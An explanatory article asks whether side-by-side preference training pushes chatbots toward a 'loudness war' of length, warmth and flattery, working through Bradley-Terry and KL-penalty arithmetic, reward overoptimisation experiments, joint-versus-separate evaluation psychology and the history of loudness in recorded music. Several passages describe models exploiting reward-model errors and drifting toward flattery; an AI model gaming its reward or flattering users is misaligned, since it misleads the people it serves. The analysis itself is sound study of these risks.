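# Does training on side-by-side preferences push language models into a loudness war?

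## The argument, and how preference training works

Preference training tunes a language model on human judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Chatbot makers apply it after the model has learned to write from large amounts of text and from worked examples. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from the judgments to score any answer, and the chatbot's model then learns to produce answers that score highly.

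Each judgment is a pairwise preference, and it may take only seconds. Critics fear that such votes reward whatever stands out in a quick comparison, such as length, bullet points, warmth or flattery. They liken this to the loudness war in recorded music, the long rise in the volume of CDs that followed, on the usual account, from the fact that the louder of two recordings tends to sound better at first. The argument has four steps:

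1. A feature wins quick comparisons by more than it is worth.
2. Training amplifies the feature.
3. Rivals copy it and escalate.
4. The feature costs users over long use.

Some steps of the argument could be true without the others. A writing style could win votes and spread from company to company without harming anyone, or it could harm people even if companies didn't compete.

### What would confirm or refute each step

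A win rate (the share of comparisons that a model or style wins) is weak evidence for the first step, because people may have good reason to like what they vote for. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert argues that style is itself valuable to people, and that a model they find more fun to use has given them something, whatever its benchmark scores. To show that a feature wins more often than its value justifies, a researcher needs pairs that differ in little besides that feature, and an independent measure of its value. Music is an unusually clean case because listeners can make a recording louder by turning a knob. If experimenters play two recordings at equal perceived loudness (loudness matching) and the louder one's advantage disappears, people had preferred it for its volume. A chatbot's answer has no equivalent control, and shortening it usually removes some content.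 If a feature still wins when judges have plenty of time and have checked the facts, that is evidence against the first step.

To say that preference training amplifies a feature is to say that the training makes it more common. Evidence for this would be a model that shows the feature more often after preference training than before, on the same prompts, and preferably more often than the answers the judges picked. If the feature was already there, or came from the worked examples or a deliberate decision by the company, then the votes did not cause it. In music, the amplification was done by people at record labels and in mastering studios rather than by an algorithm, and they could hear what they were doing.

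The case for escalation depends on the order of events and on some sign that one firm acted because of another. Similar styles at several firms aren't enough by themselves, because firms that buy judgments from the same vendors could drift the same way without any rivalry. If a stylistic feature became less common while competition stayed fierce, that would weaken the argument.

The claim about long use requires evidence that people who use a style for weeks end up less satisfied, worse informed or more dependent than people who use a plainer version, even though the style won in quick comparisons. Habituation, the fading of a response to something with repeated exposure, could strengthen or weaken the claim. Users who no longer notice a flourish lose nothing if they can skip it, but they lose a good deal of time if they must still read through it. If people still prefer the style after a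 month and do no worse with it, the last step of the argument fails, leaving only a difference in taste between the users and the critics.

### From two answers to a score

Preference training starts with human judgments of a model's replies. In an early Anthropic interface, which Lambert reproduces in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, a worker talks with the model, sees two possible replies and marks a preference between them. Anthropic's early scale had eight points, running from A far better to B far better, with no tie, but the reward model learned only which reply had won, so slight and strong preferences counted the same. The winner is only the better of the two replies, and both may be wrong. Companies also collect ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs up or down, though common practice is to train on comparisons. Preference training relies on judges because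 people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns these votes into scores. Give each answer a score r. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs the score r. For every pair in the data, the network's two scores give a probability for the judge's vote, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Afterwards it can score answers that nobody has judged.

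The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the same question changes no prediction. The escalation step relies on the same property. Suppose that a company adds a flourish that raises the score of each of its answers by 0.2, and begins to win 55% of comparisons with a rival of equal quality. If the rival adds the flourish too, the two gains cancel and the vote returns to 50%. Neither company can then drop the flourish alone without falling to 45%, and either can get ahead again only by adding more of it or something else. The race continues only while adding more keeps winning votes, so it would stop if the feature had a natural ceiling or people found it absurd in large doses.

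The size of a lead measures how often an answer wins, but not how strongly people feel about it. A 55% vote may come from a whole population that leans slightly one way, or from 55% who love a style and 45% who can't stand it. The formula assigns both the same lead. Lambert argues more broadly, in *Lecture 8*, that a reward model combines honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with the judge's culture and the voting interface. He also doubts that people have the stable rankings that a score presupposes. Preferences drift during labelling and depend on framing, and in complicated cases they can be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), which no set of single scores can represent.

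### From a score to a changed model

If the only aim were a high score, training could turn a model into something that exploits every quirk of the reward model. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) for the probability under the model in training. The objective is to maximise the average, over prompts and over the model's own answers, of

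r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

The number β sets the strength of the charge. An answer that has become twice as likely as it was at the start costs β × 0.69 each time the model gives it. One policy (that is, one set of answer probabilities) maximises this objective exactly, and Lamparth and colleagues state the standard result:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is thus the starting model with every answer reweighted by an exponential of its score, and a small β makes the reweighting severe.

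Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above so that β times the logarithm of π/π₀ serves as an implicit reward, and training raises this reward for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Under the same idealised assumptions it has the same optimum, so the arithmetic below also applies to it.

Suppose adding an opening compliment to an answer, without changing its content, makes it win 55% of comparisons with the original. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the compliment raises the answer's score by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the starting model opens with a compliment half the time, the odds of one are 1 to 1. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies these odds by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises the share of answers with a compliment to about 88%. The penalty keeps this share below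 100%. Always including the compliment would raise the average score by 0.10 and incur a penalty of 0.07, for a net gain of 0.03. At 88%, the average score rises by 0.077 and the penalty is 0.033, for a net gain of 0.044.

Other values show how much the result depends on β. Each cell in the table gives the share of answers that have the style at the optimum, if half had it at the start.

| Style's win rate | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
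|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the model uses the style exactly as often as voters chose it, and at lower values it uses the style more often than that. The model that uses the style 88% of the time would win only about 52% of comparisons against its starting version, because in half of all pairs either both answers have the style or neither does. So a large change in style can come from a very small gain in votes, which seems to be the critics' strongest mathematical argument.

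The calculation rests on assumptions that real training does not meet, so the last column of the table is not a forecast. One assumption is that the style brings the same lead on every prompt and that nothing else varies with it. In practice, style varies with content. Longer answers often do contain more, and it is hard to separate a preference for length beyond what the content warrants (length bias) from a preference for the content. Another assumption is that the reward model has learned the lead correctly. The calculation also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores. When they trained a small Llama model at β = 0.02 and left the reward unmodified, 600 steps of training did not shift its expressed confidence or its accuracy.

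The calculation's most important assumption is that training reaches the optimum. Real runs stop before then, and developers choose which version to release partly on other grounds. According to Lambert, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 released a version that scored better in mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that did best on chat benchmarks. The 88% is best read as a rough estimate of how strongly training favors the style. The figure for a real model may be well below 88%, or above it if the reward model has overrated the style.

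Reward models do make such errors, and hard training exploits them. Lambert describes a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for the human judges. The researchers used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained language models against the smaller reward models. The scores from the small models kept climbing, while the score from the large model, which counted as the truth, rose to a peak and then fell. The votes were correct by construction, so the damage came entirely from imperfect learning and hard optimisation. A tuned model's irritating manner is therefore not, on its own, evidence that side-by-side voting rewards the wrong things. Showing that requires evidence that the votes were biased.

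### Choosing between two, living with one

There is independent reason to think it could be. Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which a person sees the options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which a person sees only one, and the two can produce opposite preferences. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. He used two dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one, about $27 against $19. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered about $24, and those shown the larger one about $20. The difference between these last two groups was weak on its own (p = .1), but the reversal between joint and separate evaluation was highly significant.

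Hsee argues that this happens because some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Seeing the two dictionaries together helps students judge the number of entries, so they give it more weight. A further experiment tested this explanation with 202 students and two CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. Students favoured the player with less distortion when they saw both, and the one with the larger capacity when they saw only one. Hsee then told another group the range of distortion among players on the market, so that they could judge the figure without seeing a second player. This group favoured the player with less distortion in both conditions.

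In the dictionary example, the side-by-side choice is presumably the better one for somebody who wants to look up musical terms, and people were swayed by the cover when they judged each dictionary on its own. Hsee (1998) found a starker case, in which people valued a set of 24 intact pieces of crockery above a set that contained those same pieces, several more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they judged the sets separately. Comparison therefore sometimes corrects superficial judgments, so anyone making the loudness-war argument cannot simply assume that it creates them.

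Comparing options side by side can mislead people who will later use only one of them. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) imagine a shop with two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price, one handsome and the other ugly but slightly better in sound. Many customers buy the ugly pair because the difference in sound is plain in the shop. At home, with nothing to compare it with, they can't hear the small advantage but still have to look at the ugly speakers. Hsee and colleagues conclude that joint evaluation is probably better for finding the most valuable option, while separate evaluation may be better when the aim is to enjoy the option without the alternative at hand. They add that a neighbour may own the other pair, which would allow further comparison, and that people sometimes choose with goals other than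 their own enjoyment in mind.

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, tested the idea behind the loudspeaker story in an experiment with 243 students in China. Some students chose between recalling a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one, and 65% of them chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Among students who were assigned a task instead of choosing, those given the success and the small chocolate reported an average happiness of 2.41 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with −0.71 for those given the failure and the large chocolate. The choosers had predicted the effect of the memories fairly well but greatly overestimated the effect of ten more grams of chocolate. Hsee and Zhang distinguish differences of degree, which look important side by side but matter less in isolation, from differences of kind, such as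 pleasant versus unpleasant, whose effects people tend not to overpredict.

The evidence for this bias is mixed. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the other experiments in the 2004 paper with 824 online participants. The experiment about imagined sales of a book of poems replicated, with people who compared 80, 160 and 240 copies sold expecting larger differences in happiness than people who considered one figure alone. The experiment in which people worked through lists of pleasant or unpleasant words did not replicate. This gives weak support to a theory about experience, because the result that replicated was about imagined feelings. They did not repeat the chocolate experiment.

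If the theory is roughly right, side-by-side comparison should inflate some of the suspect features of chatbots more than others. Length is a matter of degree. A 400-word answer looks more thorough next to a 300-word one, but a reader who saw only one of them might never have felt the difference, so side-by-side votes could well overrate it. The presence or absence of flattery is closer to a difference in kind, and comparison won't necessarily exaggerate how pleasant flattery is to receive. Comparison may even help substance, since a reader can miss that one answer omits an important exception until a second answer includes it. Hsee and colleagues cite similar research on teaching, in which students rated slick lecturers with little to say above duller ones who covered the material in depth. The educational psychologist Herbert Marsh predicted that students who compared the lecturers directly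 would give the content more of the credit it deserved.

None of this evidence tests the fourth step. People in these experiments spent a few minutes with an option at most, and seeing one thing alone is not the same as seeing it for weeks. The familiar illustration of the difference between brief and long exposure is the Pepsi Challenge, a blind taste test in which most tasters chose the sweeter Pepsi, and the failure of New Coke, which Coca-Cola sweetened to win such tests. In *Sweet Sorrow*, Yglesias (2013) argues that sweetness that is pleasant in a sip becomes too much over whole cans, day after day. He offers no trial of long-term drinking, though, and he reports a rival explanation, branding. In a brain-scanning experiment by Read Montague, most people preferred Pepsi when they tasted blind, but Coke was more popular once they knew which was which.

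## How recorded music got louder, and what volume matching on streaming changed

Most accounts date the loudness war from the spread of the compact disc in the 1980s. The loudness war is a better test of the argument than soft drinks, because loudness is measured in a standard unit and many songs exist in both a quieter and a louder edition. Streaming services later removed most of the advantage of being loud, so the history also shows how the music industry responded when the incentive weakened.

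### Louder under a fixed ceiling

A digital recording stores sound as a series of numbers, and the format allows none above a fixed maximum. Engineers call this maximum 0 dBFS (decibels relative to full scale) and count down from it, so a peak at −6 dBFS reaches about half the largest possible amplitude. If a waveform would go higher, the format cuts off its top, which listeners may hear as a crunch. Listeners judge the loudness of a song mostly by its average level, however, and hardly at all by its highest instant. The difference between the two is the crest factor:

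crest factor = peak level − average level.

A rock song that peaks at 0 dBFS and averages −14 dBFS has a crest factor of 14 dB. The mastering engineer, who prepares the final version for release, can't simply turn it up, because the drum hits are already at the maximum level. She can use dynamic range compression, which narrows the gap between loud and quiet parts. One form of it is a limiter, which lowers the level for the brief moments when the signal passes a threshold. If the limiter takes 8 dB off the peaks and leaves the rest nearly untouched, the song peaks at −8 dBFS, still averages about −14, and has a crest factor of 6 dB. She can then raise the whole song by 8 dB, which brings the peaks back to 0 and the average to about −6.

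At the same volume setting, the new version is 8 dB louder, or roughly 1.7 times as loud by the usual rule that a 10 dB increase sounds like a doubling. The drum hits are now 6 dB above the average level, down from 14 dB.

Each further increase in limiting adds less loudness. *'Dynamic Range' & The Loudness War* (Deruty, Sound on Sound, 2011) gives an example in which a limiter set 6 dB below the peaks raised the quiet passages by 6 dB and the loud ones by 5 dB. A further 6 dB of limiting raised the quiet passages by another 6 dB but the loud ones by only 3 dB. There is also an absolute limit, because the crest factor is 3 dB for a pure tone and can't go below 0 dB, the value for a square wave. A race to write longer answers has no such physical limit.

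Listeners can mistake slightly louder sound for better sound. *The Loudness War* (Vickers, 2010) recounts two anecdotes from the mastering engineer Bob Katz, in which listeners heard differences of 0.2 dB (about 2% in amplitude) and 1 dB as higher quality. Controlled tests of listener preference are stronger evidence, but these anecdotes describe the belief the industry acted on.

### How much louder records became

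People wanted their recordings to be the loudest even before the CD, but on vinyl, louder sounds need wider grooves, which leave less playing time. According to *Streaming Servislerinin Normalizasyon Uygulamalarının Türkiye’deki Popüler Müzik Şarkılarına Etkileri* (Karabiber and Karahasanoğlu, 2023), a study of streaming and Turkish pop, one side of an LP could hold about 30 minutes at normal levels but as little as 10 with heavy bass. On a CD, louder sounds don't reduce the playing time.

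Estimates of how much louder music became vary widely. Vickers reports a rise of almost 20 dB in 20 years for CDs. Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, also found that music got louder, but much more slowly. Scientific American's *Is Pop Music Evolving, or Is It Just Getting Louder?* gives their rate as about one decibel every eight years, or 2.5 dB in 20 years, across 464,411 songs released between 1955 and 2010. Deruty's estimate is between the two. In about 4,500 tracks from successful or highly rated albums released between 1969 and 2010, he found that recent records were roughly 5 dB louder than those of the 1970s, with constant growth from 1982 to 2005.

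Much of the disagreement is due to differences in what was compared. If the peak stays fixed, a 20 dB rise requires an equal fall in crest factor, but in Deruty's collection the crest factor fell by only 3 dB. The 20 dB figure therefore probably comes from comparing the quietest early discs with the loudest later ones, and includes room that early CDs left unused below the digital maximum. Deruty excluded that room by first raising every track until it peaked at full scale.

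The slow rate in the largest collection has other likely causes. It is an average over 55 years, including decades before the CD, and the sample is lopsided, with 2,650 songs from 1955 to 1959 and 177,808 from 2005 to 2009. The journalist at Scientific American wondered whether the old songs are unusual because only interesting ones survived. Serrà replied that the trends also hold over short recent periods, such as 1997 to 2007, when survival can have little effect. Remastering may be a bigger problem. Deruty excluded old tracks that showed modern limiting, and he found that later remasters of the Cure's early albums were generally 5 dB louder than the originals. If a database lists remastered copies under their original dates, its old songs will look too loud and the rise too small.

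In *Dynamics and Low-Frequency Ratio in Popular Music Recordings since 1965*, Oehler, Reuter and Czedik-Eysenberg (2015) also found a significant increase in loudness and a decrease in dynamic range across the songs in the German year-end Top 40 from 1965 to 2013. The direction of the change is thus well established, and a typical rise of around 5 dB seems more credible than one of 20 dB.

Reissues of a single song give the clearest evidence that mastering caused the rise, because the performance stays the same. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* (2026) compares three releases of Nirvana's "Something in the Way", across which the crest factor fell from 17.8 to 11.3 dB. In the 2021 remaster, the peaks in the choruses level off at a limit just below the digital maximum. The web page that accompanies Vickers's *The Loudness War* includes audio of Chris Isaak's "Wicked Game" in versions from 1989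 and 2006. The earlier version scores 13 and the later one 7 on a scale closely related to the crest factor. Vickers points out the crunch of clipped bass in the chorus of the 2006 version.

### What the limiting took away

Deruty's research contradicts critics' usual claim that the loudness war destroyed dynamic range, meaning the contrast between loud and quiet. He distinguishes the crest factor from loudness range, a standard measure of how far a song's level varies over stretches of about three seconds or more. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which maintains that measure, makes a similar distinction in *Loudness in Streaming* (2021), where peak-to-loudness ratio describes microscopic variation and loudness range describes macroscopic variation. The first covers how far a snare hit jumps out of the mix, and the second covers how far a verse drops below a chorus.

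Loudness range did not fall after 1990 in Deruty's collection. He also measured how much levels varied over windows from a twentieth of a second to nearly 13 seconds, and found no clear reduction at any length. A colleague, Damien Tardieu, then analysed 20,000 songs from the EMI catalogue and again found heavier limiting without any clear fall in loudness range.

This is puzzling, since a limiter narrows the range of any recording if an engineer applies it hard enough. Deruty's explanation is that the music itself changed. Hip-hop brought sparse verses, dense choruses and very loud drums, so songs had more contrast before limiting and could lose some of it and still match the records of the 1970s. If so, the loudness war reduced contrast compared with what the same songs could have had, although listeners comparing decades would hear no loss. His result refutes the claim that modern pop has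 no quiet parts, but not the finding that peaks stand out less than they did.

*Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music* (Parmer and Ahn, 2019) used a different measure on the Million Song Dataset, which Serrà and colleagues had also studied. It found that the complexity of loudness had declined on average since the 1960s, while songs had grown more alike in loudness. This need not conflict with Deruty, because a song that alternates between one soft level and one loud level has a wide range but little complexity. The decline also began well before digital limiters existed, so limiters can't explain all of it.

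Metallica's 2008 album *Death Magnetic* made the complaint famous. *Imperfect Sound Forever* (Devine, 2013) recounts that thousands of fans signed a petition for a new master, saying the album was too loud for them to hear the details of the music. People also complained that songs from the album sounded better in the video game *Guitar Hero* than on the CD.

Deruty measured Metallica's album and found crest factors that were extremely low compared with the rest of his collection. Tracks by Kanye West and 50 Cent had similar values, but he thinks their strong percussion makes them suited to heavy limiting. Metallica's distorted guitars hold a steady level, so the album was both dense and unvarying. He found that combination in only three other songs, all by MGMT. He blames a mismatch between the mastering and the musical style, and considers similar limiting harmless or even welcome in other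 music.

The episode partly supports the critics, since people who liked the band enough to buy the record thought the mastering had spoiled it. But it also complicates their case against quick comparisons, because having a second version to compare seems to have helped fans identify the fault, much as seeing the dictionaries side by side helped Hsee's students judge them. The petitioners were also self-selected, so the petition doesn't show what most buyers thought.

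### A dilemma or a mistake

Labels made records louder even though many engineers disliked the result. Most of the evidence that they were responding to each other is testimony, but it supports that explanation directly. Karabiber and Karahasanoğlu relate that in the 1970s, record companies sent radio stations discs compiling new singles, and producers and artists who found that their song wasn't the loudest asked the engineer to make it louder. Devine reports that musicians and industry staff in the CD era also worried that rival bands would be louder.

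In *The MIR Perspective on the Evolution of Dynamics in Mainstream Music*, Deruty and Pachet (2015) analysed 7,200 tracks from well-rated albums, 150 for each year from 1967 to 2014. They found that a track's level depends more on its year than on its genre. The variance of average level was about 9 within a typical year and 14 within a typical genre, and levels in the main rock genres rose together. This gives some support to the view that rivalry across the whole market raised levels, but a new generation of limiters arriving in every studio at about the same time would also produce this pattern.

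Vickers uses game theory to separate two explanations of a loudness race. In the first, a social dilemma, loudness wins sales and each label is right to pursue it, though all of them would be better off if none did. In the second, labels mistakenly believe that loud records sell better.

Suppose heavy limiting leaves a label 1 unit worse off because of the poorer sound, and being louder than a rival takes 2 units of sales from that rival. If both labels master moderately, neither gains or loses. If only one goes loud, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both go loud, the sales effects cancel and each loses 1. Each label does better by going loud whatever its rival does (1 instead of 0, or −1 instead of −2), so both end up worse off than if they had stayed moderate. If loudness didn't affect sales, going loud would always leave a label 1 unit worse off, and either label could do better by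 stopping without waiting for the other.

Labels in a true dilemma need a rule that binds all of them, or a change that removes the advantage of being louder, whereas labels that are mistaken about that advantage need better information. A chatbot company would likewise need to know whether dropping a popular flourish would lose it users or only votes in side-by-side comparisons.

The main evidence on sales comes from Vickers (2011), in *The Loudness War*, a shorter version of his paper. He compared loudness with sales ranking for 173 albums and found no good support for the belief that louder albums sell better. He also cites Viney's study of 30 singles, which also found no significant link between loudness and commercial success.

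These results count against a large effect, but they could easily miss a small one. With 30 singles, loudness would have to explain about 13% of the variation in success to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with 173 albums, about 2%. Fame, songwriting and marketing surely affect sales far more than loudness does, and a label might accept worse sound for a gain too small for either study to detect. Comparing finished records also can't show how well a given record would have sold at another level. So the null results favour the mistake explanation, but they don't rule out a dilemma in which the gain from loudness is modest.

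Both explanations assume that loudness has little value of its own, and two writers dispute that. Deruty suggests that a dense, forward sound is a style that suits some music, such as heavy techno, but not all. His later work with Pachet makes it hard to treat loudness as a feature of particular genres, because a genre's loudness depended on when the music was released. Loudness could still have been a fashion of its period, like the big reverberant drums of the 1980s.

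Devine traces quarrels over loudness back to the 1880s. Early phonographs sounded best through ear tubes, which only one or a few people could use at a time. A horn sounded coarser, but a whole room could hear it. In 1892 a newspaper described drinkers in a Buffalo saloon using a liquor funnel in place of the tubes. Discs displaced cylinders partly because they were louder, although critics found their tone harsher. When Edison introduced disc machines in 1912 and 1913, customers' most common complaint was that they were too loud, and the company supplied wads of fabric to stuff down the horn. By the 1920s, people were used to radio's electrical amplification, and many found the company's machines too quiet.

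In Devine's account, audiences repeatedly gave up fidelity for volume because volume let them listen together and dance. That was a sensible choice, not an error caused by brief comparison. But a family with an acoustic phonograph had no easy way to make a quiet machine fill a room, whereas the owner of a CD player can turn a knob. Devine does report one practical benefit of compression that the knob doesn't replace. Compression keeps the quiet passages of a dynamic record audible over the noise in a car or a bar.

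### How a streaming service matches the volume

Loudness normalisation offered a way to remove the advantage of a louder recording. A service measures each recording and sets the playback volume so that they all sound about equally loud. The measurement follows ITU-R BS.1770, a standard of the International Telecommunication Union. Loudness is given in LUFS, a standard unit relative to the digital maximum, in which values closer to zero are louder and one unit equals one decibel. Mixgraph, a maker of audio tools, describes the steps. Two filters first adjust the signal to approximate human hearing, one lifting the high frequencies by 4 dB and the other removing rumble below about 38 Hz. The meter then calculates the energy of successive 400-millisecond blocks. It discards any block below −70 LUFS as silence, and then any block more than 10 units below the average of the rest. The average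 of the remaining blocks is the song's loudness.

Without the second cut, a band could lower a song's measured average by adding a long, quiet introduction, and the chorus would then play louder than everybody else's.

After measuring a song, the service applies a single gain to all of it. In *Loudness Normalization*, the Audio Engineering Society (AES), the main professional body for audio engineers, stresses that distributors should set this gain only once, without changing the level during the song, so that the producer's mix is preserved. Marcus Schmahl, writing for the trade site Gearnews in 2026, gives the example of a heavily limited master at −6 LUFS. Spotify aims for −14 LUFS, so it turns this master down by 8 dB. The table compares this master with the unlimited version of the rock song from earlier, treating average level and loudness as equal for simplicity.

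| | Crest factor 14 dB | Crest factor 6 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness as delivered | −14 LUFS | −6 LUFS |
| Gain the service applies | 0 dB | −8 dB |
| Loudness as heard | −14 LUFS | −14 LUFS |
| Peaks as heard | 0 dBFS | −8 dBFS |

Volume matching removes the limited version's entire loudness advantage but doesn't restore its peaks. At the same overall loudness, its drum hits are 8 dB lower than the other version's. Limiting a song only to make it louder than others therefore lowers its peaks for no benefit.

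Karabiber and Karahasanoğlu describe how the services differed in 2023. Apple Music aimed for −16 LUFS, Deezer for −15, and YouTube, Tidal and Amazon for −14. Spotify also turned quiet songs up, but only as far as their peaks allowed. It would raise a song at −20 LUFS with peaks at −5 dB only to −16 LUFS, which left the peaks 1 dB below the maximum. Spotify's paying users could choose a louder setting of −11 LUFS, which used a limiter to hold back the peaks, or a quieter one of −19.

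Streaming services also choose whether to match the loudness of songs or of albums. If a service matches every song, a quiet ballad plays as loud as the anthem that follows it. Eelco Grimm, a Dutch researcher, proposed setting each album's loudest track to −14 LUFS and keeping the loudness differences between its tracks. Grimm Audio's *Recommendation for loudness normalization by Music Streaming Services* (2017) reports that 80% of the 38 people in his test preferred this method. Tidal adopted it. Other services were interested but would act only on an official AES standard, according to Grimm Audio's *AES td1008 ends the loudness war in music*.

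Normalisation spread unevenly. Production Expert's *AES update loudness recommendations for audio only streaming* notes that Spotify at first aimed for around −11 LUFS, using an older method. Karabiber and Karahasanoğlu date its −14 LUFS system to 2017. On his page about the loudness war, Vickers had proposed that Apple could largely undercut any remaining justification for it by turning on Sound Check, its volume-matching feature, by default. By 2022 Apple had done so on new computers and phones. Ian Shepherd, a mastering engineer and long-standing campaigner against the loudness war, estimated in Production Advice's *Streaming Loudness in 2022 is 95 Percent Normalized* (2022) that services were normalising 95% of the music people heard online.

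### Whether masters became quieter

If labels had pursued loudness only to stand out from other records, masters should have become quieter as volume matching removed that advantage. But Deruty and Pachet found that loudness had already peaked in 2007, a decade before Spotify adopted its −14 LUFS target, so that target can't explain why the decline began. They projected a return to pre-1990 loudness by about 2020 and to the old crest factors by 2026.

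There was already reason for doubt in the German charts. Oehler and colleagues found that dynamics recovered between 2004 and 2010, but that the hits became louder and less dynamic again from 2011 to 2013. The results may differ because the German sample consists of the year's biggest sellers, while the other consists of albums that reviewers and listeners rated highly. Competition for attention is presumably fiercer among the biggest sellers.

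Later studies show little sign that loud mastering has generally declined, though none uses a good measure to track similar kinds of records from before to after the introduction of normalisation. The largest, *Analyzing Loudness Aspects of 4.2 Million Musical Albums* (Grimm, 2019), used Tidal's catalogue and found evidence of the loudness war's development. However, Grimm was looking for the best target level for a streaming service and did not compare masters from before and after normalisation. Tamer (2021) studied popular playlists on streaming services and concluded that heavily compressed production persists even though normalisation would allow dynamic contrast to return.

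In a Turkish study, Karabiber and Karahasanoğlu measured ten popular songs from each of three years. The average was −9.3 LUFS in 2012, −8.4 in 2016, the last year before Spotify's change, and about −14 in 2022. They concluded that levels had become standardised, but they had recorded the 2022 songs from Spotify's player with normalisation switched on, so the last average reflects Spotify's setting rather than the loudness of the masters.

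The paper's peak-to-loudness ratios are a better clue to how loud the masters were, because a constant gain moves peaks and average level together and leaves the ratio unchanged. This ratio, which is closely related to the crest factor, averaged 9.3 dB in 2016 and 10.1 dB in 2022. For 2012 the paper's summary gives 11 dB, but the ten songs it lists average about 10.2. A master with a ratio of 10.1 dB and peaks at the digital maximum has a loudness of about −10 LUFS. The 2022 hits were therefore probably mastered within a decibel or two of the earlier ones, but ten songs a year are too few to support a more precise conclusion.

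*Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (2024) reports that about 79% of the masters in its dataset were louder than −14 LUFS, and 91.55% were louder than −16. Most masters were still louder than the level at which Spotify and Apple would play them. These percentages make the masters seem louder than they were, because a master at −13 LUFS counts the same as one at −6, and many in this collection are close to −14.

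Recent hits can be far louder. According to Mastering The Mix's *Mastering Trends for 2026*, "APT", one of the most-streamed songs on Spotify in 2025, reaches −5.4 LUFS in its loudest few seconds, and its level barely changes between sections. Shepherd predicted in 2009 and again in 2015 that the loudness war would soon end. He now admits in Production Expert that he was too optimistic and that mainstream releases routinely reach −8 LUFS or louder. *Recording artist career comparison through audio content analysis*, a study of individual rock acts, found that energy levels never really returned to what they were before 1994, although percussive energy eased a little after 2010 and the same bands still released quiet songs.

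Some people in the business nevertheless consider the war over. John Kellogg, an executive at the audio company Xperi, told a writer for SoundStage! Solo that "it's all LUFS now". He and Shepherd can both be right, because most listeners no longer hear one song play much louder than the next, but labels still release masters that would do so without volume matching.

### Why the loud masters persisted

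One explanation is that the people who approve a master don't hear it as the public does. *Can We Stop the Loudness War in Streaming?*, a feature in the AES's journal, blames artists' unwillingness to sound quieter than the loudest stream they hear, and notes that they can compare their own files with streams on the same computer. In Shepherd's informal poll of a Facebook audio group, more than 75% of artists, engineers and producers said they turned normalisation off to hear the music as it really is, compared with 17% of ordinary users. The respondents chose to take part, but the gap is very wide. A loud master may now win an artist's quick studio comparison of two versions of a song, but lose that advantage when the public streams it.

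A second reason is that a louder file still sometimes plays louder. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* points out that people often bypass or disable normalisation and that devices handle it inconsistently. SoundCloud did not normalise at all in 2023. An artist who expects even a few important listeners to hear the file at full level has some reason to keep it loud, particularly if most of the audience will never notice the harm to the sound.

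Steady loudness may still give a song an advantage after normalisation. Karabiber and Karahasanoğlu suggest that songs with little variation in loudness could stand out in a playlist even at the same average level, and that they suit phones and headphones in noisy places. Mastering The Mix similarly argues that "APT" feels louder than its rivals largely because its loudness is more constant. None of them tests this on listeners. If they are right, matching the average still leaves a smaller contest over how long a song can stay near its maximum.

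Finally, musicians and their audiences may have come to like the sound. After two decades of loud records, many of them expect a finished pop song to sound that way, and a client may think an engineer's more open version sounds weak. If so, they would still prefer loud records when loudness no longer gives a competitive advantage, and no change to playback would remove that preference.

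## Listening tests with the volume matched

A heavily limited master usually plays louder than a gentler one, so a listener who prefers it may like what the limiter did to the sound or only the extra volume. Asking people which it was doesn't help much. Croghan's *Perceived Quality of Recorded Music Processed through Compression Hearing Aids* (2013) reports an experiment she first published in 2012 with Kathryn Arehart and James Kates. Listeners judged which of two versions of a rock excerpt had the larger changes in loudness. They heard larger changes as the limiting went from none to moderate, although a limiter can only reduce them. They seem to have mistaken a louder recording for a more dynamic one.

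Matching the loudness of two recordings removes volume as a reason to prefer one, so any remaining preference must come from something else in the recording. An unmatched comparison is still useful because it resembles listening to the radio, or to a shuffled playlist on a device without normalisation. If the same people do both tests, the difference between the results shows how much of a loud record's advantage comes from volume.

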